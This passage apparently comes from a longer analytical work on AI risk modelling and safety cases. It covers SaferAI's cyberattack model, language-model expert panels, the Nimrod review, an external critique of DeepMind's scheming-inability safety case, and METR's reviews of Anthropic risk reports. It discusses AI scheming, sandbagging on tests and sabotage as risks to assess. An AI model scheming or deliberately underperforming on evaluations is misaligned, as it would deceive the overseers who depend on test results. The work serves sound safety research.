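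In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculated harm fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts' rationale was that the AI of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. The researchers also attributed the drop to the shape of the estimates. The baseline ranges often had a long tail on one side, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ones.

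That can reverse a result. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose mean depends on its lowest value a, its most likely value m and its highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose that without AI the damage is most likely $2 million, but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million. The mean is $5 million. An expert then says that AI would raise the most likely damage to $3 million, and gives a range of $2 million to $4 million, which makes the mean $3 million. The expert thinks AI makes attacks worse, but the risk model shows a 40% drop in mean damage, only because the expert gave too narrow a range.

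The human experts expected AI to increase the harm from ransomware much more than the simulated ones did, in places by over ten times as much. On the chance of success at each stage the two groups differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed about the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage, where the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. Three quantities that are each 70% too low give a total that is

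1 / 0.3³ ≈ 37

times too low. The human experts' distribution also had such a long upper tail that its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people perhaps should when they know their colleagues disagree with them. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

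### Five steps that rise and fall together

The simulation can be falsely precise even when every expert gives honest, sensible ranges. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.3 if AI is poor at that kind of work and 0.7 if it is good. Nobody knows which, so the analyst treats both values as equally likely.

If the analyst draws each step's value separately, the average for each step is 0.5, and the average chance that all five succeed is

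0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

But an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the steps rise and fall together completely, there are only two possibilities, and the average is

(0.3⁵ + 0.7⁵) / 2 = (0.002 + 0.168) / 2 ≈ 8.5%.

| | Steps vary separately | Steps vary together |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of success, five steps | 3% | 8.5% |
| Results, five steps | between 0.6% and 7.2% in 94% of cases | 0.2% or 17%, equally likely |
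| Average chance of success, ten steps | 0.1% | 1.4% |

An analyst who wrongly assumes that the steps are independent gets an average nearly three times too low, but the range is the bigger problem. Drawing the values separately, the analyst would report with 94% confidence that the chance of success lies between 0.6% and 7.2%. If the steps move together, the true chance is certain to lie outside that range. Splitting the attack into more steps increases the error, and with ten steps the average is 14 times too low. This resembles the common-cause failure that reactor engineers learned to look for, but the shared cause here is a fact about AI that nobody knows yet.

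SaferAI's method accounts for some of the dependence between its estimates. Experts estimate the chance that an attack succeeds at each stage, assuming it got through the previous one and given a stated level of AI ability. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every stage, the whole run is pessimistic. But the simulation draws each value separately from that expert's ranges, so it can combine a high value for one stage with a low value for the next even if the expert thinks both depend on the same thing. The method also ignores the likelihood that more criminals would join in if attacks became easier. Murray and colleagues knew of statistical tools that link such quantities but left them out to keep the method simple.

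Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), also from SaferAI, complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Modelling dependence is difficult because five quantities have 10 possible pairs and 14 have 91, and each pair would need a number that nobody has measured.

### Language models in place of experts

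If language models could stand in for experts, they would remove a long-standing obstacle to elicitation, its cost. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested this idea more thoroughly than SaferAI had. Mario Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyberattack report. The procedure is a Delphi study in which five copies of a language model each play a different specialist, and another copy summarises their answers between rounds.

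Nobody knows the true chance that a given cyberattack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on related questions with known answers. They took the published scores of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
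|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Estimated and actual scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations dropped to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two, so the panels were evidently using what they knew about the systems. The ranges were less impressive, containing the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

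Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, an earlier SaferAI study, two panels had estimated how likely criminals with AI were to develop a piece of malware. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 percentage points of one panel on average, but it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other, because the two panels were 16.6 points apart.

In SaferAI's ransomware study, the language models' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but differed for the number of attackers and attempts. The models also put the ransom far too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. The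 human answers revealed the mistake, and the models' written reasons made it easy to trace. An analyst who used language models to save the cost of a human panel would not have had the human answers.

The third study was about melting ice sheets. For 2050, with strong warming, the human experts' median estimate of sea-level rise was 120 mm, and both language models' was about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

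Even perfect agreement with human experts would not validate the simulated experts, because nobody has validated the human estimates either. The agreement may not even meet Goldman's condition for counting as evidence, because a language model learned about cybersecurity largely from what people in the field have written and will tend to repeat their mistakes. The benchmark test shows that a language model can estimate how an AI system ranks against its rivals, but SaferAI needs to know what a benchmark score implies about crime. Metallurgists face the same gap when they use five-year tests to predict how a canister will hold up over the next ten thousand years.

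Five simulated experts also provide far fewer than five independent opinions. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas run on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. After they had read the summary, they differed by only 0.5 points, while the same persona run on different language models still differed by 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between language models, because the final spread of one panel is too narrow. They call their validation partial and say that no test of this kind could provide final proof.

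SaferAI's study is also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench defined what the best AI of the time could do, and the same model then estimated how much such an AI would help criminals. It sometimes gave a lower estimate of harm for an AI that could do a harder task, although the researchers had told it that such an AI could do all the easier ones too.

### What the modellers think is missing

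In 2026 several of the SaferAI researchers joined a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling and helped write the resulting paper. In it, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but AI risk models describe catastrophes that have not occurred and that the models are meant to help prevent.

Ordinary cybercrime is a poor source of the missing data. Attackers publish little about their failures, victims often keep quiet, and sources disagree widely about the damage. Public lists of software flaws generally do not record whether attackers used AI to exploit them. As more criminals use AI for routine work, researchers will also find it harder to observe a baseline of attacks without it, and may have to run controlled trials to establish one.

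Benchmarks are a weak proxy too. A good score shows that an ability exists, but is little evidence of how often criminals will use it or how much harm they will do. Neither of SaferAI's two benchmarks tests the manipulation of people, although the scenario with the largest increase depends on it. Developers can also train AI systems to do well on a benchmark, and AI systems may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. On Cybench, GPT-4o scored 12.5% in May 2024, and the best score that SaferAI used, from October 2025, was about 55%. Once AI systems can do every task, SaferAI's scale cannot distinguish a more capable system from a less capable one.

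Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models were worth building with such poor data, because extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". The paper recommends keeping several different risk models and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of safeguards by effectiveness, which may be all a decision maker needs. A matching ranking is stronger evidence if the models use different experts, benchmarks and assumptions.

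The paper also suggests testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. Researchers could give novice hackers a challenge with and without AI, as in the biology trial, and compare the difference in results with the experts' estimate for that stage. They could also check how much the model's result changes when an input changes, on the grounds that an input with little effect need not be accurate. This check can mislead, as it did at Yucca Mountain, where the fuel cladding looked unimportant only because the modellers had given it a narrow range.

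### Two other ways to build the model

Jackson and co-authors have proposed an alternative to SaferAI's approach, based on a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply together its estimates for the stages of a single attack. The alternative includes the defenders' measures and the causes that several stages share, and calculates the probability that the overall threat crosses a threshold at which a government or company should act.

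A network of this kind can correct the five-step example. The analyst adds a box for "AI is good at this kind of work", gives it a 50% chance of being true, and draws an arrow from it to every step. Each step then has a 0.7 probability of success if the statement is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the network gives the correct 8.5% probability that all five steps succeed.

The repair takes 11 numbers instead of five, and the count rises quickly with more causes. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. It is the better choice where analysts can name a few shared causes and have some evidence about them. Without evidence, analysts still have to guess about dependence,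 though the network lets readers see the guess.

Both approaches can only cover attacks somebody has thought of. SaferAI's has particular trouble with new attacks because it multiplies a baseline, which is zero for an attack that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those someone has only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet, and aims to move as many as possible out of the last group.

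Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure in which one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a second group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. They want to keep the two groups independent, which should stop the writers from deciding how likely their own stories are. An agency then publishes the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, and the process repeats. The American government already does part of this for terrorism by giving insurers an invented attack on a named street corner and asking how much they would lose.

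This could well lengthen the list of dangers, and Rasmussen's reactor study shows what an incomplete list can miss. It is less likely to produce good probabilities, because underwriters learned their trade on events that recur and would get no feedback on these. Adding detail also makes a story easier to believe but less likely to be true. A story with five details, each of which has a 20% chance given the ones before, has a probability of 0.03%. Underwriters need the combined probability of all the stories that end in similar damage, so they have to decide which details matter.

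### Criticising a model part by part

Murray and colleagues defend their numbers on the grounds that experts can see exactly where they disagree with them. A critic can dispute the 40% in an estimate that AI raises an attacker's chance of getting through one stage from 25% to 40%, but would find little specific to dispute in a statement that AI "significantly" increases cybercrime.

This worked in the ransomware study, where the breakdown showed that the gap between the human and simulated experts came from quantities such as the number of attackers, so researchers now know which estimates to work on. The defence holds when the mistake is in one of the parts, the modellers have published that part with their reasons, and someone has evidence about it.

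Checking each part separately does not catch mistakes in how the parts relate or in what was left out. In the five-step example, a critic could examine each of the five estimates and find nothing wrong, even though the total was nearly three times too low. Similarly, a reader who checks the nine included scenarios won't find one that is missing.

The total can also be roughly tested. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage does not change, that is strong evidence against the model. A tenfold rise should show up even in poor crime statistics, though a rise of a third could easily be missed. But SaferAI's model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders do not adapt. If the damage stays flat, its supporters can say that safeguards worked or that companies improved their security, much as Downer says nuclear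 experts explain away accidents. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure the attackers' access and the defenders' improvements separately, and predict beforehand how much each should affect the damage.

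## Safety cases for AI, and what an external review found

SaferAI's model estimates how much harm attackers using AI might do in a year. A company about to release a particular system has a narrower need, to know whether that system is safe enough. Posiva answered that kind of question about its repository with a safety case, and several AI developers now want to do the same. Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough, and that a safety case is one way to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked on safety case templates since 2024. Its researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues add in *Safety Cases* that these documents could help companies keep the safety promises they have already made.

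### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, *evidence* is something people have observed or measured, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Many safety cases for AI rest on an *inability* claim, meaning that the system can't do a certain dangerous thing.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system cannot give a beginner significant help with breaking into a company's network. |
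| Evidence | In a trial, 100 beginners with the system broke into a practice network no more often than 100 without it. |
| Argument | The practice network resembled real ones, the beginners resembled likely attackers, and the trial was big enough to detect significant help. |
| Defeater | The practice network was so secure that no beginner could have broken in, with or without help. |

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. The one in the table makes the evidence worthless, because the trial would have had the same result whether the claim was true or false. A defeater can also contradict the claim directly. For example, a second trial might find that the system doubled the success rate. The authors can respond with new evidence, a safer system or a narrower claim. If some doubt remains, they have to say how much and why it is acceptable.

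The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, because the link often seems obvious to whoever wrote the case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this gap in a published template for cyberattacks. In the template, evidence is given for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but no argument connects the two.

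Inability arguments stop working once a system gains the dangerous ability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of argument that developers could use next, both for systems that could do harm. A *control* argument is that the developer prevents the harm, and a *trustworthiness* argument is that the system can be relied on not to cause it.

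### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A safety case can look complete and still miss a fatal hazard. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) blames leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of his 2009 review, adds that the fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling, and that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed.

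The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and ended in March 2005, eighteen months before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented its work as complete.

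His explanation concerned attitudes more than engineering. An essay in the London Review of Books quotes his finding that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as an exercise in producing documents rather than analysis.

Thirty years of flying without such a fire was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If these fires happen at random, that record shows, with 95% confidence, only that they occur across the fleet less than about once every ten years. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had flown with all three for only about 12 years. Twelve years without a fire could rule out only a rate above about one every four years.

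Haddon-Cave also blamed QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work and did so poorly. By Goldman's condition, approval from an adviser that checks poorly is little evidence of safety.

### Does the format encourage the mistake?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases make this kind of failure more likely. People whose task is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this *confirmation bias*. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is *unsafe*. She also complained that most writing about safety cases consisted of opinions and instructions, with hardly any data on whether safety cases make systems safer.

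Haddon-Cave had a similar worry and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

Yet Haddon-Cave's review also gives defenders of safety cases some of their best evidence. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that authors who worked with proper skill and care would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is plausible, because an inspector can see a hot pipe near a possible fuel leak. But if defenders dismiss every failed safety case as badly done, no accident could count against the format. Downer made the same complaint about reactor accidents.

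Defenders also reply that the format allows an adversarial search for flaws. Authors can list defeaters, and reviewers can write *counter-cases*, the best arguments they can build that the system is not safe enough. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt still thinks that safety cases would have bad effects on how AI developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies only to bad safety cases.

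These replies address the format of safety cases better than the motives of the people who write them. An author whose employer wants to release a system may choose defeaters that are easy to answer, while outsiders have less reason to do that.

### Six outsiders read a DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues followed Leveson's advice on a real example. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they took a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Six people worked on this about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The Finnish regulator and its experts put about 750 times as much effort into Onkalo.

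Mary Phuong and her colleagues at DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, their argument was:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would also need *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is in.
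2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

This structure makes step 2 fairly robust. Someone who is 90% sure that the model lacks each ability, on independent grounds, can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But the conclusion also depends on step 1. If the same person is only 70% sure that an AI would need both abilities, the argument supports the conclusion with a confidence of just

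0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 69%,

and better tests of the model would hardly raise it.

The reviewers found little support for step 1. DeepMind's researchers had cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that an AI needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers concluded that these works support at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The claim that an AI needs stealth rested on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's researchers described their evidence for this premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

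The reviewers offered two counter-examples in which the normal checks failed, so faulty code could cause damage without exceptional stealth. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

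CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind's researchers had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion, so its loss did not meet that threshold. Both events were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns an AI that acts on purpose, but CrowdStrike still refutes the premise as DeepMind's researchers wrote it. They could try to repair the premise by limiting it to deliberate sabotage, but they would then need evidence about how often employees attempt sabotage and how often they succeed.

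The researchers had left the scope of the case vague, as well as the meaning of severe harm. They wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that people attach to it, or whether the case covered harm from honest mistakes.

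The researchers also had not justified how long the case would stay valid. AI developers are working to improve some of the abilities whose absence this safety case relies on, because those abilities also make a product more useful, whereas nobody at Onkalo is trying to make copper corrode faster. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observations by DeepMind would show that it was no longer valid.

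They weighed the evidence for step 2 by asking whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This is Goldman's condition again, applied to tests instead of experts. An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that a model lacks some ability, and a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model *with* the ability would fail only 10% of the time, seeing the model fail raises the reader's confidence to

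(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96%.

But a model with the ability might fail the tests more often, either because they are a poor guide to real use or because the model deliberately does badly on them, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If such a model would fail 60% of the time, the same result raises the reader's confidence only to 79%.

The reviewers thought DeepMind's results moderately confirmed that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked them in deployment. They gave no figures, because figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

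The team then wrote three counter-cases, arguing that the tests could not show that the abilities were absent, that the safety case relied on human oversight but barely described it, and that testing a finished product is not enough without checks on the organisation that makes it. Experience in nuclear safety supports the last argument well. The drum at WIPP burst because of a bad packing instruction at Los Alamos, and no test of WIPP's salt would have revealed the mistake.

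### What the reviewers praised and could not see

The reviewers also praised DeepMind's researchers for presenting their argument clearly and for designing thoughtful tests, which they published for others to use. The researchers were unusually open about how much depended on those tests and about some of the ways they might be wrong. By arguing that the model was unable to do harm, they avoided the harder problem of proving that its goals were the intended ones. The reviewers wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind. Because DeepMind published its safety case, outsiders also had much more to criticise than they would at a company that published none.

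The reviewers had only published documents to work with, apart from a clarification of the main claim before they started and a chance for DeepMind to comment on their draft. They saw no model of the whole system and no internal analysis of hazards. Some of the gaps they found may therefore exist only in the published paper. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

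They did not test the model themselves either, so they have shown weaknesses in the argument without showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

A team that looks for faults will find some in any safety case, so the number it finds means little. Some of the faults this team listed were departures from the format of *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped to develop, and such departures do not make a system dangerous. The weakness of step 1 matters much more, because the whole conclusion depends on it and a reader can confirm the problem by looking up the two cited works.

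### Putting a number on confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, examined twelve published methods for calculating how much confidence remains in a safety case once its doubts have been listed. Some used Bayesian networks, and others used the belief and plausibility arithmetic that Lohn proposes for AI catastrophe. The inventors had usually supported a method with one example in which it gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found that every method could also give an implausible answer. They concluded in 2017 that such methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was ready.

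It is easy to see how a calculation can go wrong. Suppose that a safety case covers ten hazards and that an analyst simply averages the confidence in each. If the authors are 99% confident about nine of them and have no evidence at all about the tenth, the average is

(9 × 0.99 + 0) / 10 ≈ 89%.

A safety case that had ignored the Nimrod's hot pipe could still have scored 89%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried two stricter methods on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. One method multiplies the confidence in each part, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 100%.

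| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding up doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 98% | 87% | 86% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives the lowest possible overall confidence, however the parts are related. If the parts are either all true or all false, the overall confidence equals the confidence in any one part. With 90% confidence in each of the seven parts, the overall confidence could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

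To be 95% confident in the whole seven-part fragment, a reader needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such figures, especially for judgments about the future. Most experts in Cooke's panels were poorly calibrated, so there is little reason to trust an expert to distinguish 99.3% from 98%.

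Independent arguments for the same claim would strengthen a safety case for AI, as they did for the Large Hadron Collider. But such arguments are hard to make independent for AI systems, because sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, could undermine every argument that relies on testing the model.

Overall confidence is also different from the risk itself. Suppose the claim is that a system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious cyberattack. A reader is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the chance is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The formula of Ord and colleagues then gives an overall chance of up to about 6 in 10,000.

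Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggested that panels of language models could estimate the probabilities for the separate parts, partly because anyone could repeat the procedure. However, repeating it would not reveal a mistake the models share, as when Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts underestimated the ransom.

They still thought the exercise worthwhile, because it makes authors look for doubts and decide which to deal with first. A doubt deserves early attention if it would greatly lower the overall confidence, is likely to prove justified and takes little effort to resolve. Assurance 2.0 also addresses the missing tenth hazard by having assessors check the logic and resolve the defeaters before they calculate anything. Following this order, the team that reviewed DeepMind's case calculated no overall confidence, because too many defeaters remained for a number to mean much.

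### What older industries would ask for

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice it refers to. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. People who write AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished system is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong.

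Older industries start a safety case when design begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Engineers list the hazards, remove the ones they can and reduce the rest. They record all this in a *hazard log*, and a named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For an AI system's knowledge of weapons, the record might begin with the training data, which a developer cannot clean completely, then cover the training that teaches the system to refuse dangerous requests and the extra safeguards for requests that get through. It would end with the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

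Feakins and colleagues give a more measurable example. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for scheming, reported a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Under the older practice, somebody would have to explicitly accept the remaining fraction or fund more work to reduce it.

It is also unclear which harms count as hazards. Some AI researchers limit safety cases to catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the harm is that large, and who decides this.

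Their criticism of the AI cases is convincing, but the older practices offer no guarantee of safety, since the Nimrod had a hazard log too. Some also depend on things AI lacks. For example, a carmaker can follow an industry standard that specifies how much rigour each level of danger requires, but no such standard exists for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to be hard to apply to AI.

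Under British safety law, the owner must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule could help even where the possible harm includes human extinction. But if extinction counts as an infinite loss, no cost is ever disproportionate, and the owner can never stop reducing the risk. Otherwise somebody has to put a finite value on the loss and estimate its probability, and such estimates differed widely in the forecasting tournament.

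### Practice and law in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company admitted that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in complex new ways at each level of ability.

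Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safety reviews the company now requires. A model has to pass one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or cancel the release.

These are internal reviews, but in November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

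METR has reviewed Anthropic's *risk reports*, which, like safety cases, argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed with the assessment. For a later model, METR reviewed two drafts so that Anthropic could respond to criticism before publishing the revised version. METR found the evidence in the second draft generally clear, but said some places needed more analysis (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

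Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. As with DeepMind's case, the conclusion may be true even though the argument for it is weak. The disagreement also makes METR's earlier agreement more valuable, because it shows that METR does not approve whatever Anthropic sends it.

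METR saw material that outsiders could not, but only because Anthropic chose to share it. The team that read DeepMind's case needed nobody's permission, but had to guess at what DeepMind had left out. Outside review also remains optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for an external review of its risk reports, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

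California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires more disclosure than earlier law did. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to TensorFeed's summary. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. DeepMind's researchers had not defined severe harm, but the act sets a threshold for catastrophic risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

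The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on why they consider each model's risks acceptable, which comes close to a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both the Act and the code.

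Neither law requires a developer to wait for a regulator to approve its argument, the way Posiva had to. OpenAI has supported two California bills that would add more outside checking. It describes one as covering infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other as covering standards for AI auditors.
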